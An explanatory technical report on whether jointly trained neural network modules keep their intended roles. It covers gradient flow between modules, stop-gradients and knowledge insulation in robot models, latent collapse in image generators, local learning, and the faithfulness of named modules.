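# Whether specialized modules stay specialized when neural networks are trained end to end

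## Modules, specialists and joint training

A modular neural network is built from distinct parts, each usually designed for a separate job, such as interpreting camera images or steering. Engineers can train the parts one at a time and then connect them, or connect them first and train the whole network on a single measure of success. Training the whole network at once often gives better performance, but it doesn't guarantee that each part will do its intended job and only that job.

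Whether modules stay specialized matters for AI safety because some proposals depend on components that stay narrow. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggested that dividing broad tasks among components with restricted competence could help make AI safe. In a summary of the report, Rohin Shah doubted that such structured systems would keep up with systems trained end to end.

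### How a network learns

A neural network is, in effect, a very long arithmetic expression. Its inputs are numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or codes for fragments of text. These pass through successive layers of small processing units, called neurons, and come out as a prediction or an action. The strength of a connection between two neurons is called a weight. The weights and the network's other adjustable numbers are its parameters. Before training, the parameters have random values and the output is useless.

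Training is meant to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.

Take the smallest possible network, one that multiplies its input by a single weight $w$. With $w = 2$, an input of 3 gives an output of 6. If the right answer is 9 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is also 9. Raising $w$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ would lower the loss by about $18\varepsilon$, so the gradient is −18, and the training program moves $w$ against the gradient, which here means upward. A step of 0.01 times the gradient takes $w$ to 2.18, the output to 6.54 and the loss to about 6.05. Repeated steps bring $w$ close to 3. The rule for a network with billions of parameters is the same:

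$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size.

Backpropagation makes this practical by computing the whole gradient in one backward sweep. The sweep starts from the error at the output and works back a layer at a time, using the result for each layer to calculate the result for the layer before it. The calculation does not depend on what a layer is meant to do. It does require every part of the network to be differentiable, which means roughly that a small change in any parameter produces a small, computable change in the output.

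Some division of labour appears in neural networks even when no programmer assigns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey from more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The case is harder when designers assign roles and want the network to keep to them.

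### Modules in a chain and modules in parallel

A module is a part of a network with its own parameters and a defined place in the computation. A module boundary is the point where one module's output becomes another's input. The interface is the signal that crosses the boundary, together with its intended meaning.

These definitions are deliberately minimal. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), starts from a richer idea, in which strongly interconnected components correspond to the functions they perform and each module serves a unique purpose. Designers hope for this, but using it as a definition would assume that a module's purpose survives training, which is the question this report examines.

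Modules can be arranged in a chain, with each one processing the output of the one before. For example, a perception module turns camera images into a description of the scene, and a planning module turns that description into movements. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, built roughly this kind of chain for a robot that had to screw a cap onto a bottle and place a coat hanger on a rack. Image-processing layers reduced each camera image to a set of feature points (positions in the image). Further layers combined these points with the robot's configuration and computed motor torques. The whole network had about 92,000 parameters, tiny by current standards.

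Modules can also be arranged in parallel. In language models, the common form is the mixture of experts, a layer with many parallel sub-networks, only a few of which process each token (a word or piece of a word). These sub-networks are called experts, but they need not have expertise in any subject. A small learned function, the router, chooses the experts for each token, and the layer combines their outputs. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained such models with 128 experts, 8 of which process each token. Each model has 14 billion parameters in total and uses about 1 billion per token.

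A specialist would be something different in each of these layouts. In the robot, every image passes through both vision and control, so a specialist is a module that performs one stage of the work. In a mixture of experts, a specialist would be a module that handles one kind of input. Large language models often contain both layouts, because each mixture layer is part of a chain of layers.

### Training the parts together

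Joint training, also called end-to-end training, means updating several modules together on one shared loss whose gradients reach all of them. In a mixture of experts, this usually means training the experts, the router and all the shared layers from random initial values. Engineers can instead train each module on its own objective or, as Pfeiffer and colleagues describe, add modules to a trained network and train only the new modules while the original parameters stay frozen.

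The main argument for joint training is that it works. Levine and colleagues compared it with training vision and control separately, and found that the jointly trained robot performed more consistently and generalized better. Their explanation is that the perception layers can adapt to what the task needs, while the control layers can adapt to imperfect perception. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) lists a more general advantage. Training optimizes the final goal at every step, so nobody has to invent a separate objective for each module and hope that it serves the whole system.

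The price, for anyone who wants specialists, is that the plan drops out of the procedure. Glasmachers imagines a "brain" with modules for vision, language, memory, planning and motor control. The designer picks the roles, but never assigns them formally; the wiring only suggests them, and nothing forces a module to learn its role and no other. Checking afterwards is hard as well, because the contents of a trained network are so opaque. (The paper is a position paper, and its main worry is that joint training will become slow or fail outright in complex systems. The point about roles stands even where training succeeds.)

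Levine and colleagues first trained the robot's vision layers to predict facts with a definite right answer, such as the positions of objects, and then switched to end-to-end training on the task itself. A low loss on the task requires good torques, but it requires accurate object positions only so far as good torques depend on them.

### Why the wiring does not settle the function

When modules are trained jointly on a shared loss, the boundary between them need not determine what each one computes. Suppose a designer uses two modules to convert weeks into hours, each of which multiplies its input by one weight. The designer intends the first module to convert weeks into days, with a weight of 7, and the second to convert days into hours, with a weight of 24. Joint training scores only the final answer, so any two weights whose product is 168 work equally well. The weights could be 168 and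 1, in which case the first module does the whole conversion and the second passes the result along. They could also be −2 and −84, in which case the signal between the modules is a negative number that corresponds to no unit of time anyone uses.

A network's architecture partly constrains what each module does. A module with no connection to the camera cannot interpret images unless another module passes the information on, and a module with very few parameters has limited capacity. Within these limits, training determines how the modules divide the work, and an observer has to measure that division.

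Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish structural from functional modularity. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network divides into discrete groups of neurons that are densely connected internally and sparsely connected to each other. Functional modularity is the degree to which the parts perform specialized and distinct functions. In small artificial networks, they found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional modularity. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, similarly observe that a modular architecture is compositional by design, but its modules are not guaranteed to specialize. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested parallel modules on synthetic tasks with known rules. They note that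 backpropagation still has to find the right specialization, and report that it often does so imperfectly.

A network can also have specialized parts that its wiring does not separate. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore define a module as the subset of weights responsible for a chosen task, and look for such subsets inside ordinary networks. They freeze a trained network and then learn a mask that switches each weight on or off, with a penalty that favours switching off weights the task does not need. The weights left on are the functional module, and they may be scattered across every layer.

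### Three senses of specialization

Even "functional specialization" is too coarse a phrase, because different tests for it can disagree. Three senses need separate names:

- **Selective use:** the module is active mainly on inputs from its own domain.
- **Stand-alone use:** the module, or a small group of modules, can do its domain's work without the rest of the system.
- **Containment:** removing the module removes the capability, and the module lacks capabilities outside its domain.

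Suppose a company trains a language model with some shared layers, a medical module and a coding module. The router sends 95% of the tokens in medical questions to the medical module and 95% of the tokens in coding questions to the coding module. Both modules are specialists by the standard of selective use. An engineer then deletes one module at a time, leaving the shared layers unchanged. The table shows three possible results, using invented figures. Each cell gives the percentage of medical questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage of coding questions answered correctly.

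| Modules left in place | Selective use only | Selective and stand-alone use | All three senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| Medical only | 40 / 30 | 88 / 60 | 88 / 3 |
| Coding only | 55 / 50 | 70 / 88 | 3 / 88 |

A module can handle 95% of the medical tokens and still fail at medicine by itself. Suppose a nurse asks for the dose for an 18 kg child at 15 mg per kg. Nearly every token goes to the medical module, but the numbers go to the coding module, which learned arithmetic early because code is full of it. Without the coding module, the system can't calculate the answer, 270 mg. A drop in performance after a module is deleted is also weaker evidence of where knowledge is stored than it seems. In a system with selective use only, deleting the coding module lowers the score on medical questions by 50 points, while deleting the medical module lowers it by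 35. Someone judging by the size of the drop would wrongly conclude that the medical knowledge is in the coding module.

In the middle column, each module has learned its own arithmetic, so the medical module can work without the coding module. Containment still fails, because the coding module learned a good deal about drugs and doses from hospital software and its documentation in the coding data. The medical module also learned some programming from papers on medical statistics. If a developer deleted the medical module to keep the system out of medicine, the system would still answer 70% of the medical questions.

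Specialization is also incomplete in real networks. Wang and colleagues took an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and kept only the experts that its router favoured for a subject such as physics or history. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they kept a quarter of the experts and by about 15 when they kept an eighth, so the favoured experts are evidently not enough to match the full model on that subject.

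Csordás and colleagues in effect tested the other two senses, stand-alone use and containment, on networks that had to compute two separate sums, each modulo 100. In a recurrent network (one that processes its input over several time steps), the weights selected for the first sum, used alone, were 100% accurate on that sum and 1% accurate on the other, about the rate of guessing. With those weights removed, the network was 2% accurate on the first sum and 100% accurate on the second. It showed both properties even though nobody had designed modules into it. A plain feedforward network did equally well on the stand-alone test, but after the removal it still got the first sum right about 20% of the time, with wide variation between runs, so some of its ability to compute that sum lay outside the weights that were sufficient for it.

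Containment is the hardest sense of specialization to establish, partly because a skill that seems missing may only be dormant. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which small modules for fields such as virology and cybersecurity sit beside a large core that always runs. The virology module never runs without the core, so only the two together can be used as a stand-alone model. To check whether deleting a module had removed a capability or only hidden it, they retrained each reduced model on about half a million tokens from the missing field and measured how much of the capability returned. The reduced models resisted relearning about as well as models that had never seen the field's data. Roland and colleagues add that even those models should partly recover the capability with substantially more data or computing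 power, so any finding of containment is relative to how much of each was used in trying to restore it.

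## How gradients from one module change another, and what blocking them does

In a chain of modules, the gradient that reaches an early module during backpropagation depends on the modules after it, so a module that was working correctly can change because a later one was wrong. Engineers can prevent this with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes values forward unchanged but blocks the gradient going back. Researchers still disagree about whether they should, and most of the recent evidence comes from robotics.

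### The correction that an early module receives

Take a module $f$ with parameters $\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a signal $h = f(x)$, and a module $g$ that turns this signal into the output $y = g(h)$. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $\theta$ is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

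From left to right, the factors measure how the loss changes with the output, how the output changes with the signal $h$, and how $h$ changes with the parameters of $f$. The formula does not include the correct value of $h$, such as the true distance when $h$ is supposed to be a distance in metres. Training therefore moves $f$ in whatever direction improves the final output, given what $g$ currently does with $h$.

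The middle factor, $\partial g/\partial h$, makes the gradient for $f$ depend on the current state of $g$. If $g$ ignores part of $h$, the factor is zero for that part, and $f$ receives no correction for it, however wrong it is. If $g$ is new and its parameters are still random, the direction of $f$'s updates depends on those random values.

### What the shared loss leaves open

In the weeks-to-hours example, any two weights with the product 168 did equally well. The same freedom exists for larger linear modules, which multiply their input by a matrix. Let $h = Ax$ and $y = Bh$, and let $M$ be any invertible matrix. Replace $A$ with $MA$ and $B$ with $BM^{-1}$:

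$$y = (BM^{-1})(MA)x = BAx$$

Every output is the same as before, so the loss is too. Suppose $h$ holds a robot's distances from the walls on its left and right. Training could just as well settle on their sum and difference, since $g$ can recover the left-hand distance by adding these and halving the result. In general, the $n$ numbers in an interface can be replaced by any $n$ weighted sums of them from which $g$ can recover the originals, which leaves $n^2$ weights free.

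Non-linear layers allow fewer exact substitutions than linear ones. *Noether* (2021), a paper on quantities that stay constant during training, notes that linear layers have a much larger group of these symmetries than layers with the non-linear functions it studies. But a flexible non-linear module can recode a signal in ways no matrix could, and a flexible module after it can undo the recoding. In practice, much as with linear layers, low loss is evidence that $f$ and $g$ work together but only weak evidence about what passes between them.

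### A worked example

The freedom in the interface matters more because training can change a module that is already correct. Suppose a robot has to reach an object $x$ metres away, and its motor should run for 2 seconds per metre. A distance module outputs $h = ax$, and a motor module sets the running time to $y = bh$. At the start $a = 1$, so the distance is correct, and all of the error is in the motor module, where $b = 1.5$ makes the motor stop too early.

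With an object 1 metre away and the loss $\tfrac12(ab-2)^2$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-2)\,b = -0.75, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-2)\,a = -0.5$$

The accurate module gets the larger correction, because its gradient contains the factor $b$, which happens to be larger than $a$.

To find where training ends, it helps to use gradient flow, the idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Both parameters then move continuously against their gradients, and

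$$\frac{d(a^2)}{dt} = -2ab(ab-2) = \frac{d(b^2)}{dt}$$

so $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. It starts at $1 - 2.25 = -1.25$. Training stops when $ab = 2$, and the only positive pair that meets both conditions is $a \approx 1.21$ and $b \approx 1.65$. The robot now reaches the object perfectly, while the distance module reports an object 1 metre away as 1.21 metres away. If the motor module had started at $b = 3$, the distance module would have ended at about 0.69. The units of the signal depend on an accident of initialization in a different module.

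*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) proves the matrix version of this conservation law: for a linear network with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, gradient flow preserves $W_2^{\top}W_2 - W_1W_1^{\top}$. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives such laws from the invariance of the loss. In the robot example, scaling $a$ up and $b$ down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction and training cannot correct a drift along it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) points out that the law holds for gradient flow but not for ordinary gradient descent, which takes finite steps. In the robot example, steps of 0.1 times the gradient change $a^2 - b^2$ by less than 0.5%.

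One simple remedy is to freeze $a$ at 1, which forces the motor module to correct its own mistake, so $b$ goes to 2. Another is to add a second loss, $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, which also leads to $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the only point where both losses are zero. The two remedies give different results if the distance module starts out wrong. At $a = 0.8$, freezing would preserve the error and push $b$ to 2.5, whereas the added loss would correct it. However, the added loss requires true distances for training. It sets the units of the signal, but the signal can still carry other information besides distance.

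A stop-gradient matters most when the modules' objectives conflict. Suppose the motor module cannot raise $b$ above 1.5 for some mechanical reason. If the two losses have equal weight and the gradient passes between the modules, the distance module settles at $a \approx 1.23$, exaggerating the distance to compensate for the weak motor, and the motor runs for 1.85 seconds. With a stop-gradient between the modules, only the loss on $a$ reaches the distance module. Its estimates stay accurate, but the motor runs for 1.5 seconds and falls well short. Levine and colleagues counted this kind of mutual compensation as an advantage of joint training, and it does improve task performance.

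### Co-adaptation

After joint training, the distance module and the motor module depend on each other's particular behaviour, so neither works well with a replacement. This is called co-adaptation. For example, a correct replacement for the motor module, with $b = 2$, would run the motor for 2.43 seconds instead of 2.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found that layers trained together can depend on each other in ways that retraining only some of them doesn't recover. They trained an eight-layer image classifier to 62.5% accuracy on 500 classes of photographs. They then froze its first few layers, gave the remaining layers new random parameters and trained those again on the same photographs. Upper layers that worked well with the frozen ones existed, because the original network had them, but training didn't always find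 them. The rebuilt network matched the original when they froze only the first one or two layers. It did worse when they froze the first three to six, especially at four or five. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers held "fragile co-adapted features", which gradient descent could find when training the layers together but not when training the upper ones alone. When they let the copied layers learn as well, the loss in accuracy disappeared.

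In a companion test, the upper layers had to learn 500 different classes. Accuracy fell again, and comparison with the first experiment made it possible to separate two causes. Broken co-adaptation caused most of the drop after cuts at layers 3 to 5, while features specific to the original classes caused most of it after cuts at layers 6 and 7. So a module can transfer badly without being specialized, because it has been separated from the layers it was trained with.

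Later work on joining parts of different networks suggests that much of the dependence comes from how each network encodes its signals. Model stitching takes the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, freezes both, and trains a small layer between them. As *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts, Csiszárik and colleagues showed in 2021 that a single affine layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) could match the internal signals of image networks that shared an architecture but had different random starting values. The stitching layer plays the role of the matrix $M$ above, translating one network's encoding into the other's. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which even networks with different architectures could be joined without a significant drop in performance.

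*Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020) trained networks to have interchangeable parts, but reports considerable drops in accuracy when the networks were split at a late layer. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) notes that a poorly trained stitching layer can easily disrupt a network. Even a good stitching layer requires extra training, so an engineer can't assume that a module with the right nominal function will work when plugged in.

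### Knowledge insulation in robots

The most thorough test of blocking gradients between two modules comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Its robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers start with a backbone, a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web, and attach an action expert, a smaller network that computes the movements. The action expert is a single fixed module, not one of many parallel experts with a router. Engineers hope the backbone's knowledge of objects and language will carry over to the robot.

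In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that this hope often fails under joint training. In one test, a robot running the company's earlier model, π0, was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead. Their explanation is that the action expert starts with random parameters, so the gradients it sends into the backbone early in training interfere with what the backbone has already learned. This follows from the middle factor in the chain rule.

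Their remedy, knowledge insulation, puts a stop-gradient between the two. The modules are not arranged end to end, so this takes some care. They run side by side, layer by layer, and meet only in the attention layers, where each token collects information from other tokens. A token's query determines how strongly it draws on each other token, by comparison with that token's key, and what it collects is a weighted sum of the tokens' values. Write $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for queries, keys and values, with the subscript $b$ for backbone tokens and $a$ for action tokens. The attention weights are

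$$\begin{pmatrix} P_{bb} & 0 \\ P_{ab} & P_{aa}\end{pmatrix} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\begin{pmatrix} Q_b K_b^{\top} & 0 \\ Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b^{\top}) & Q_a K_a^{\top}\end{pmatrix} + A\right)$$

and the collected information is

$$\begin{pmatrix} E_b \\ E_a \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} P_{bb}V_b \\ P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a \end{pmatrix}$$

The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The mask $A$ sets the scores of forbidden connections to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight, so the backbone never uses information from the action expert. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, applies only where the action expert attends to the backbone's keys and values. The expert still receives the same information from the backbone, but its errors no longer change the backbone's weights.

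A backbone cut off in this way would learn nothing about robots. Driess and colleagues therefore also train it to predict the robot's movements as discrete tokens, using the FAST compression scheme. They consider the stop-gradient sensible only with this added training. They also keep training the backbone on captions, questions about images and other vision-language data. The action expert learns the same movements as continuous values through flow matching. It receives a short sequence of future actions mixed with random noise and learns the direction from the noise to the real actions. When the robot runs, only the expert produces movements, because producing them token by token is slow. π0-FAST, an earlier model that worked token by token, needed about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement.

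The table compares knowledge insulation with the alternatives, mainly in two tests on real robots: putting objects into a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, and clearing a table by sorting dishes from trash.

| Method | How the backbone learns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge insulation | From action tokens and vision-language data, with the expert's gradients blocked | Best task performance, good at following instructions |
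| Joint training | The same, but with the expert's gradients let through | Trouble following instructions in the drawer test, good results in clearing the table |
| π0 | From the expert's gradients alone, on robot data | Poor at following instructions |
| π0-FAST | From action tokens alone, with no expert | Good at following instructions, but took twice as long to clear the table |
| HybridVLA | From both kinds of action, with tokens able to read the continuous actions | Much worse in the drawer test |
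| Transfusion | By producing the continuous actions itself | Good results in clearing the table, but slower |
| OpenVLA-OFT | By producing all the actions in parallel | Good at following instructions, lowest performance in clearing the table |
| Frozen backbone | Not at all | 0% performance |

Freezing the backbone blocks every gradient, which preserves what it knows but also stops it from learning. The robot could do nothing useful with a frozen backbone, because a model trained on web images does not represent what a robot needs in order to move. Blocking only one gradient can still let the backbone learn from the others.

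When trained on data from many kinds of robot, π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance in clearing the table. This difference can't be attributed to the stop-gradient alone, because π0 lacked the action tokens and the vision-language data as well. The insulated model learned about as fast as π0-FAST, which suggests that the action tokens account for most of the speedup, though they add about 20% to the computation in each training step.

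The stop-gradient and the vision-language data each helped preserve the robot's ability to follow language instructions. Without either, the robot followed instructions less well. With the vision-language data mixed in, a jointly trained robot could follow them well even when the expert's gradients were not blocked. Continued training on that data apparently repairs or prevents the damage that the expert's gradients would do. Vision-language data also mattered most for handling objects absent from the robot's training.

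The evidence has weaknesses. In their real-robot tests, Driess and colleagues ran only ten trials per task for each model. On DROID, a public robot benchmark, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, a difference smaller than the 0.09 uncertainty on each score. On the long tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the insulated model succeeded 85.8% of the time, below the 94.5% reported for OpenVLA-OFT.

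Knowledge insulation keeps the action expert's gradients out of the backbone, but the two modules' functions still overlap because the method also trains the backbone to do the expert's job. The expert depends entirely on the backbone, but the insulated backbone can produce movements as tokens, though slowly, so it could still control a robot if the expert were removed.

### What later robot models found

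Knowledge insulation spread quickly. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, describe how Physical Intelligence itself came to use it. π0.5's backbone was trained on action tokens first, and the expert was added in a later phase. The stop-gradient then helped merge the two phases in a variant of π0.5 and in its successor, π0.6. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge insulation for a robot that carries out laboratory protocols in simulation, also after a first phase on action tokens. By November 2026, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) listed it as a refinement that applies across the different ways of producing robot actions.

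Adoption of knowledge insulation isn't evidence that it works, and few adopters tested it separately. In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) tested it by training a two-armed robot with and without insulation, and with and without written descriptions of subtasks. They ran 150 trials of each version. Insulation raised the success rate from 17.3% to 26.0% without the subtask descriptions and from 24.7% to 28.0% with them. Each success rate has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the larger gain is suggestive and the smaller one could easily be chance.

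*Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, is the most direct challenge. Earlier comparisons, it observed, had not separated the effect of blocking the expert's gradients from the effect of training the backbone on action tokens. The researchers varied the two independently, first in a model that drives a car, and continued vision-language training in every version. They call the choice gradient routing, a name that other researchers use for deciding by data label which parameters each example may update. The table gives route progress, a measure of how far the car gets along its route, averaged over 827 simulated scenes.

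| What trains first | Tokens, gradients blocked | Tokens, gradients flowing | No tokens, gradients blocked | No tokens, gradients flowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Backbone | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Action expert | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

Without action tokens, letting the gradients flow helped under every training order. The chain rule would lead us to expect this, since blocking the gradients leaves the backbone with no direct training signal about what the car should do. With tokens, letting the gradients flow still helped when the two modules trained together from the start. It made no difference only when the backbone had trained first and had already learned about driving from the tokens.

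Hancock and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated robot arms. In their reconstruction of π0.5, letting the gradients flow raised task progress from 19.5% to 30.7% with tokens and from 10.3% to 32.9% without them. In a second model, MolmoAct2, it raised progress from 22.0% to 24.3% with tokens and from 14.5% to 36.5% without them. Blocking the gradients also did not consistently improve the explanations that the driving model wrote.

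This contradicts Driess and colleagues less than it first appears. They too had found that vision-language data could protect the backbone without a stop-gradient, and Hancock and colleagues used such data throughout. The two groups disagree mainly about performance. Driess and colleagues found that models completed fewer tasks after joint training, while Hancock and colleagues found that they completed more. But the conditions differed considerably. Driess and colleagues tested physical robots and scored whether they obeyed instructions, while Hancock and colleagues measured progress in simulators and did not test broadly for lost knowledge. Hancock and colleagues also trained each version only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs. More progress did not always mean safer driving either. With tokens, when one module had trained first, the cars with free gradients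 had more at-fault collisions.

A third arrangement shows that the damage depends on which loss the gradients come from. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, added a module to a robot model that predicts where the gripper will next touch something. The original model succeeded in 93.1% of simulated tasks. When the new module's gradients could reach the backbone, success fell to 85.5%, and on tasks where the robot has to work out from the instruction which goal to pursue it fell from 90.6% to 62%. With a stop-gradient, and a connection that passed the module's findings to the action expert, average success rose to 96.2%. Yet the action expert's own gradients flowed into the backbone in every version, including the successful one. Knowledge insulation blocks precisely those gradients. (An and colleagues ran each version once, and measured the 85.5% in a preliminary configuration,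 so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

The same experiments show how a dependence between modules begins. An and colleagues tried connections whose weights started at zero, which leaves the original model undisturbed, and connections whose weights started at random values. The weights that started at zero barely grew, and silencing one of those connections after training changed almost nothing, although the new module's presence during training had improved results on some tasks. In a preliminary test with a random starting connection, silencing it cut success on the goal tasks by 28 points. The action expert had learned to rely on a signal that was present from the start of training. Whether one module comes to rely on another can thus depend on the connection's starting weights, which are unrelated to either module's job.

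### When the easiest signal is an empty one

Unblocked gradients can destroy the interface between modules in image generators, whereas in the robots they at worst erase some of the backbone's knowledge. Many image generators have two modules. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and can expand the latent back into an image. A diffusion model learns to produce new latents by training on real ones mixed with noise. Engineers usually train the autoencoder first and then leave it fixed. Joint training is attractive because the autoencoder could learn to produce latents that suit the diffusion model.

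*SpeeDiff* (2026) reports that when gradients from the diffusion loss update the autoencoder without further safeguards, the diffusion model reaches a very low loss, but the latents lose the information needed to rebuild the image. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* (2025) describes latents that shrink to nearly a single point, and traces this collapse to a term in the loss that grows with the spread of the latents.

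A one-number latent makes the reason plain. Let $z$ vary across images with variance $s^2$, and let $\varepsilon$ be noise with variance 1, both following a bell curve. The diffusion model sees an equal mixture of the two and has to predict $z - \varepsilon$. The lowest average squared error that any model can reach is

$$\frac{4s^2}{s^2+1}$$

which is 2 when $s = 1$ and about 0.04 when $s = 0.1$. By shrinking its latents tenfold, the autoencoder removes 98% of the error without the diffusion model learning anything about images. In the limit every image has the same latent, and the model can find the noise by subtraction. The target of the loss is itself the output of a module that the loss is training.

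The known remedies differ in how much of the gradient they block. REPA-E, a joint training method from 2025, blocks all gradients from the diffusion loss to the autoencoder and trains both modules through a separate loss that aligns the diffusion model's internal features with those of an already trained image model. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* places a stop-gradient only on the target latent, so the diffusion loss no longer trains the autoencoder to shrink the target but still influences it through the noisy input. For text, *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) adds losses that penalize latents from which the original content cannot be recovered, and uses a warm-up period for the gradients from the diffusion model to the encoder.

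Joint training can be stable, but it isn't necessarily better. *Unified Latents (UL)* (2026), whose main method trains in two stages, describes two attempts to train everything in one stage. The first was stable, but its FID, a measure of the difference between generated and real images (lower is better), never fell below 2. The second reached an FID of about 4.

### Blocking the gradient at every boundary

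Local learning puts a stop-gradient between all the modules of a network, so that no gradient passes from one to another. Each module then needs its own training signal, which usually comes from a small extra network, called an auxiliary head, trained to predict the final answer from that module's output. Engineers discard the heads after training. They usually choose local learning for efficiency. Under backpropagation, an early module has to keep its intermediate results in memory until the gradient has come back through all the later modules, whereas a module with a local loss can update immediately.

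Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, used local learning to train language models with up to 2 billion parameters. They believe they are the first to train language models of over a billion parameters from scratch this way. Earlier versions of local learning gave every head its own readout, the large matrix that converts internal signals into scores for each possible next token. *SOLO* instead gives all the heads a read-only copy of the final module's readout. The copy carries some information from the last module to the earlier ones, but no module receives the gradient of a later module's loss.

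Quality fell modestly. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. All the models were trained on 15 billion tokens.

| Model size | Ordinary backpropagation | SOLO, two modules | SOLO, four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
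| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed within one percentage point of backpropagation. With four modules, the gap in perplexity narrowed from 11.2% to 6.1% as the models grew. In return, the method reduced peak memory for intermediate results from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes when Yin and colleagues spread a 96-layer model over eight processors. The freed memory allowed training up to 1.44 times as fast as the best comparable run with backpropagation.

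The heads add more computation as the number of modules grows, since every module except the last needs one. With two modules, they add 11 to 13% to the computation per token. With eight, they would have added 89% at the smallest size. Yin and colleagues did not test eight modules, mixture-of-experts models, or any training after the initial phase.

Blocking gradients between modules did not make them specialize here. Every module was trained to predict the next token, and each learned a rough version of the whole task. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with four modules, the first module's output alone reached a perplexity of 28.20, about as good as the complete 340-million-parameter model trained by backpropagation. The later modules refined its predictions. For the modules to do different jobs, an engineer would have to write a different local loss for each. Glasmachers noted that joint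 training avoids this work.

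## Whether the signals between modules keep their intended meaning

Some designers want people to be able to read the signals between modules. One module might pass on the positions of the dogs in a photograph, a score for bone spurs in an X-ray, or a question in plain English. As with the robot's distance module, a loss on the final result does not ensure that these signals keep their intended meaning. The size of the shift varies a lot in practice. Researchers have measured it in networks of named modules, in classifiers that must predict human concepts before they answer, and in teams of language models that write to each other.

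### Modules with names

A neural module network assembles a small program for each question. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs in an image and counts them, picks out the black ones and counts those, and checks whether the two counts are equal. Every program that has to find something uses the same "find" module. People can inspect each step, but engineers usually train the modules only on whether the final answer is right.

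Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether each module does the job its name describes. In their visual test, the network takes two images and a sentence, and predicts whether the sentence is true of them. Each module gives every candidate box in the images a probability of belonging to its output. Experts drew the correct boxes for each step in 536 examples, and the researchers compared these with the boxes the module had given a probability above 0.5. They measured the match with an F1 score, which is high only when a module picks most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the object detector that proposes the boxes misses some objects. The researchers supplied the correct program every time, so the network couldn't fail by choosing the wrong modules.

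With the most flexible version of the "count" module, the network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost matching the 71.7% of a model without named modules. The network's F1 score was 0.11. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but "count" still produced the right number.

The flexible "count" module could do this because it received the boxes' visual features along with the probabilities, so it could find the objects itself. Subramanian and colleagues tried replacing it with a plain sum of the probabilities. The sum doesn't use the image, so it is right only if the earlier modules are. However, it counts an object twice when two boxes overlap. A third version, the graph counter, has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to discount overlapping boxes without using the visual features.

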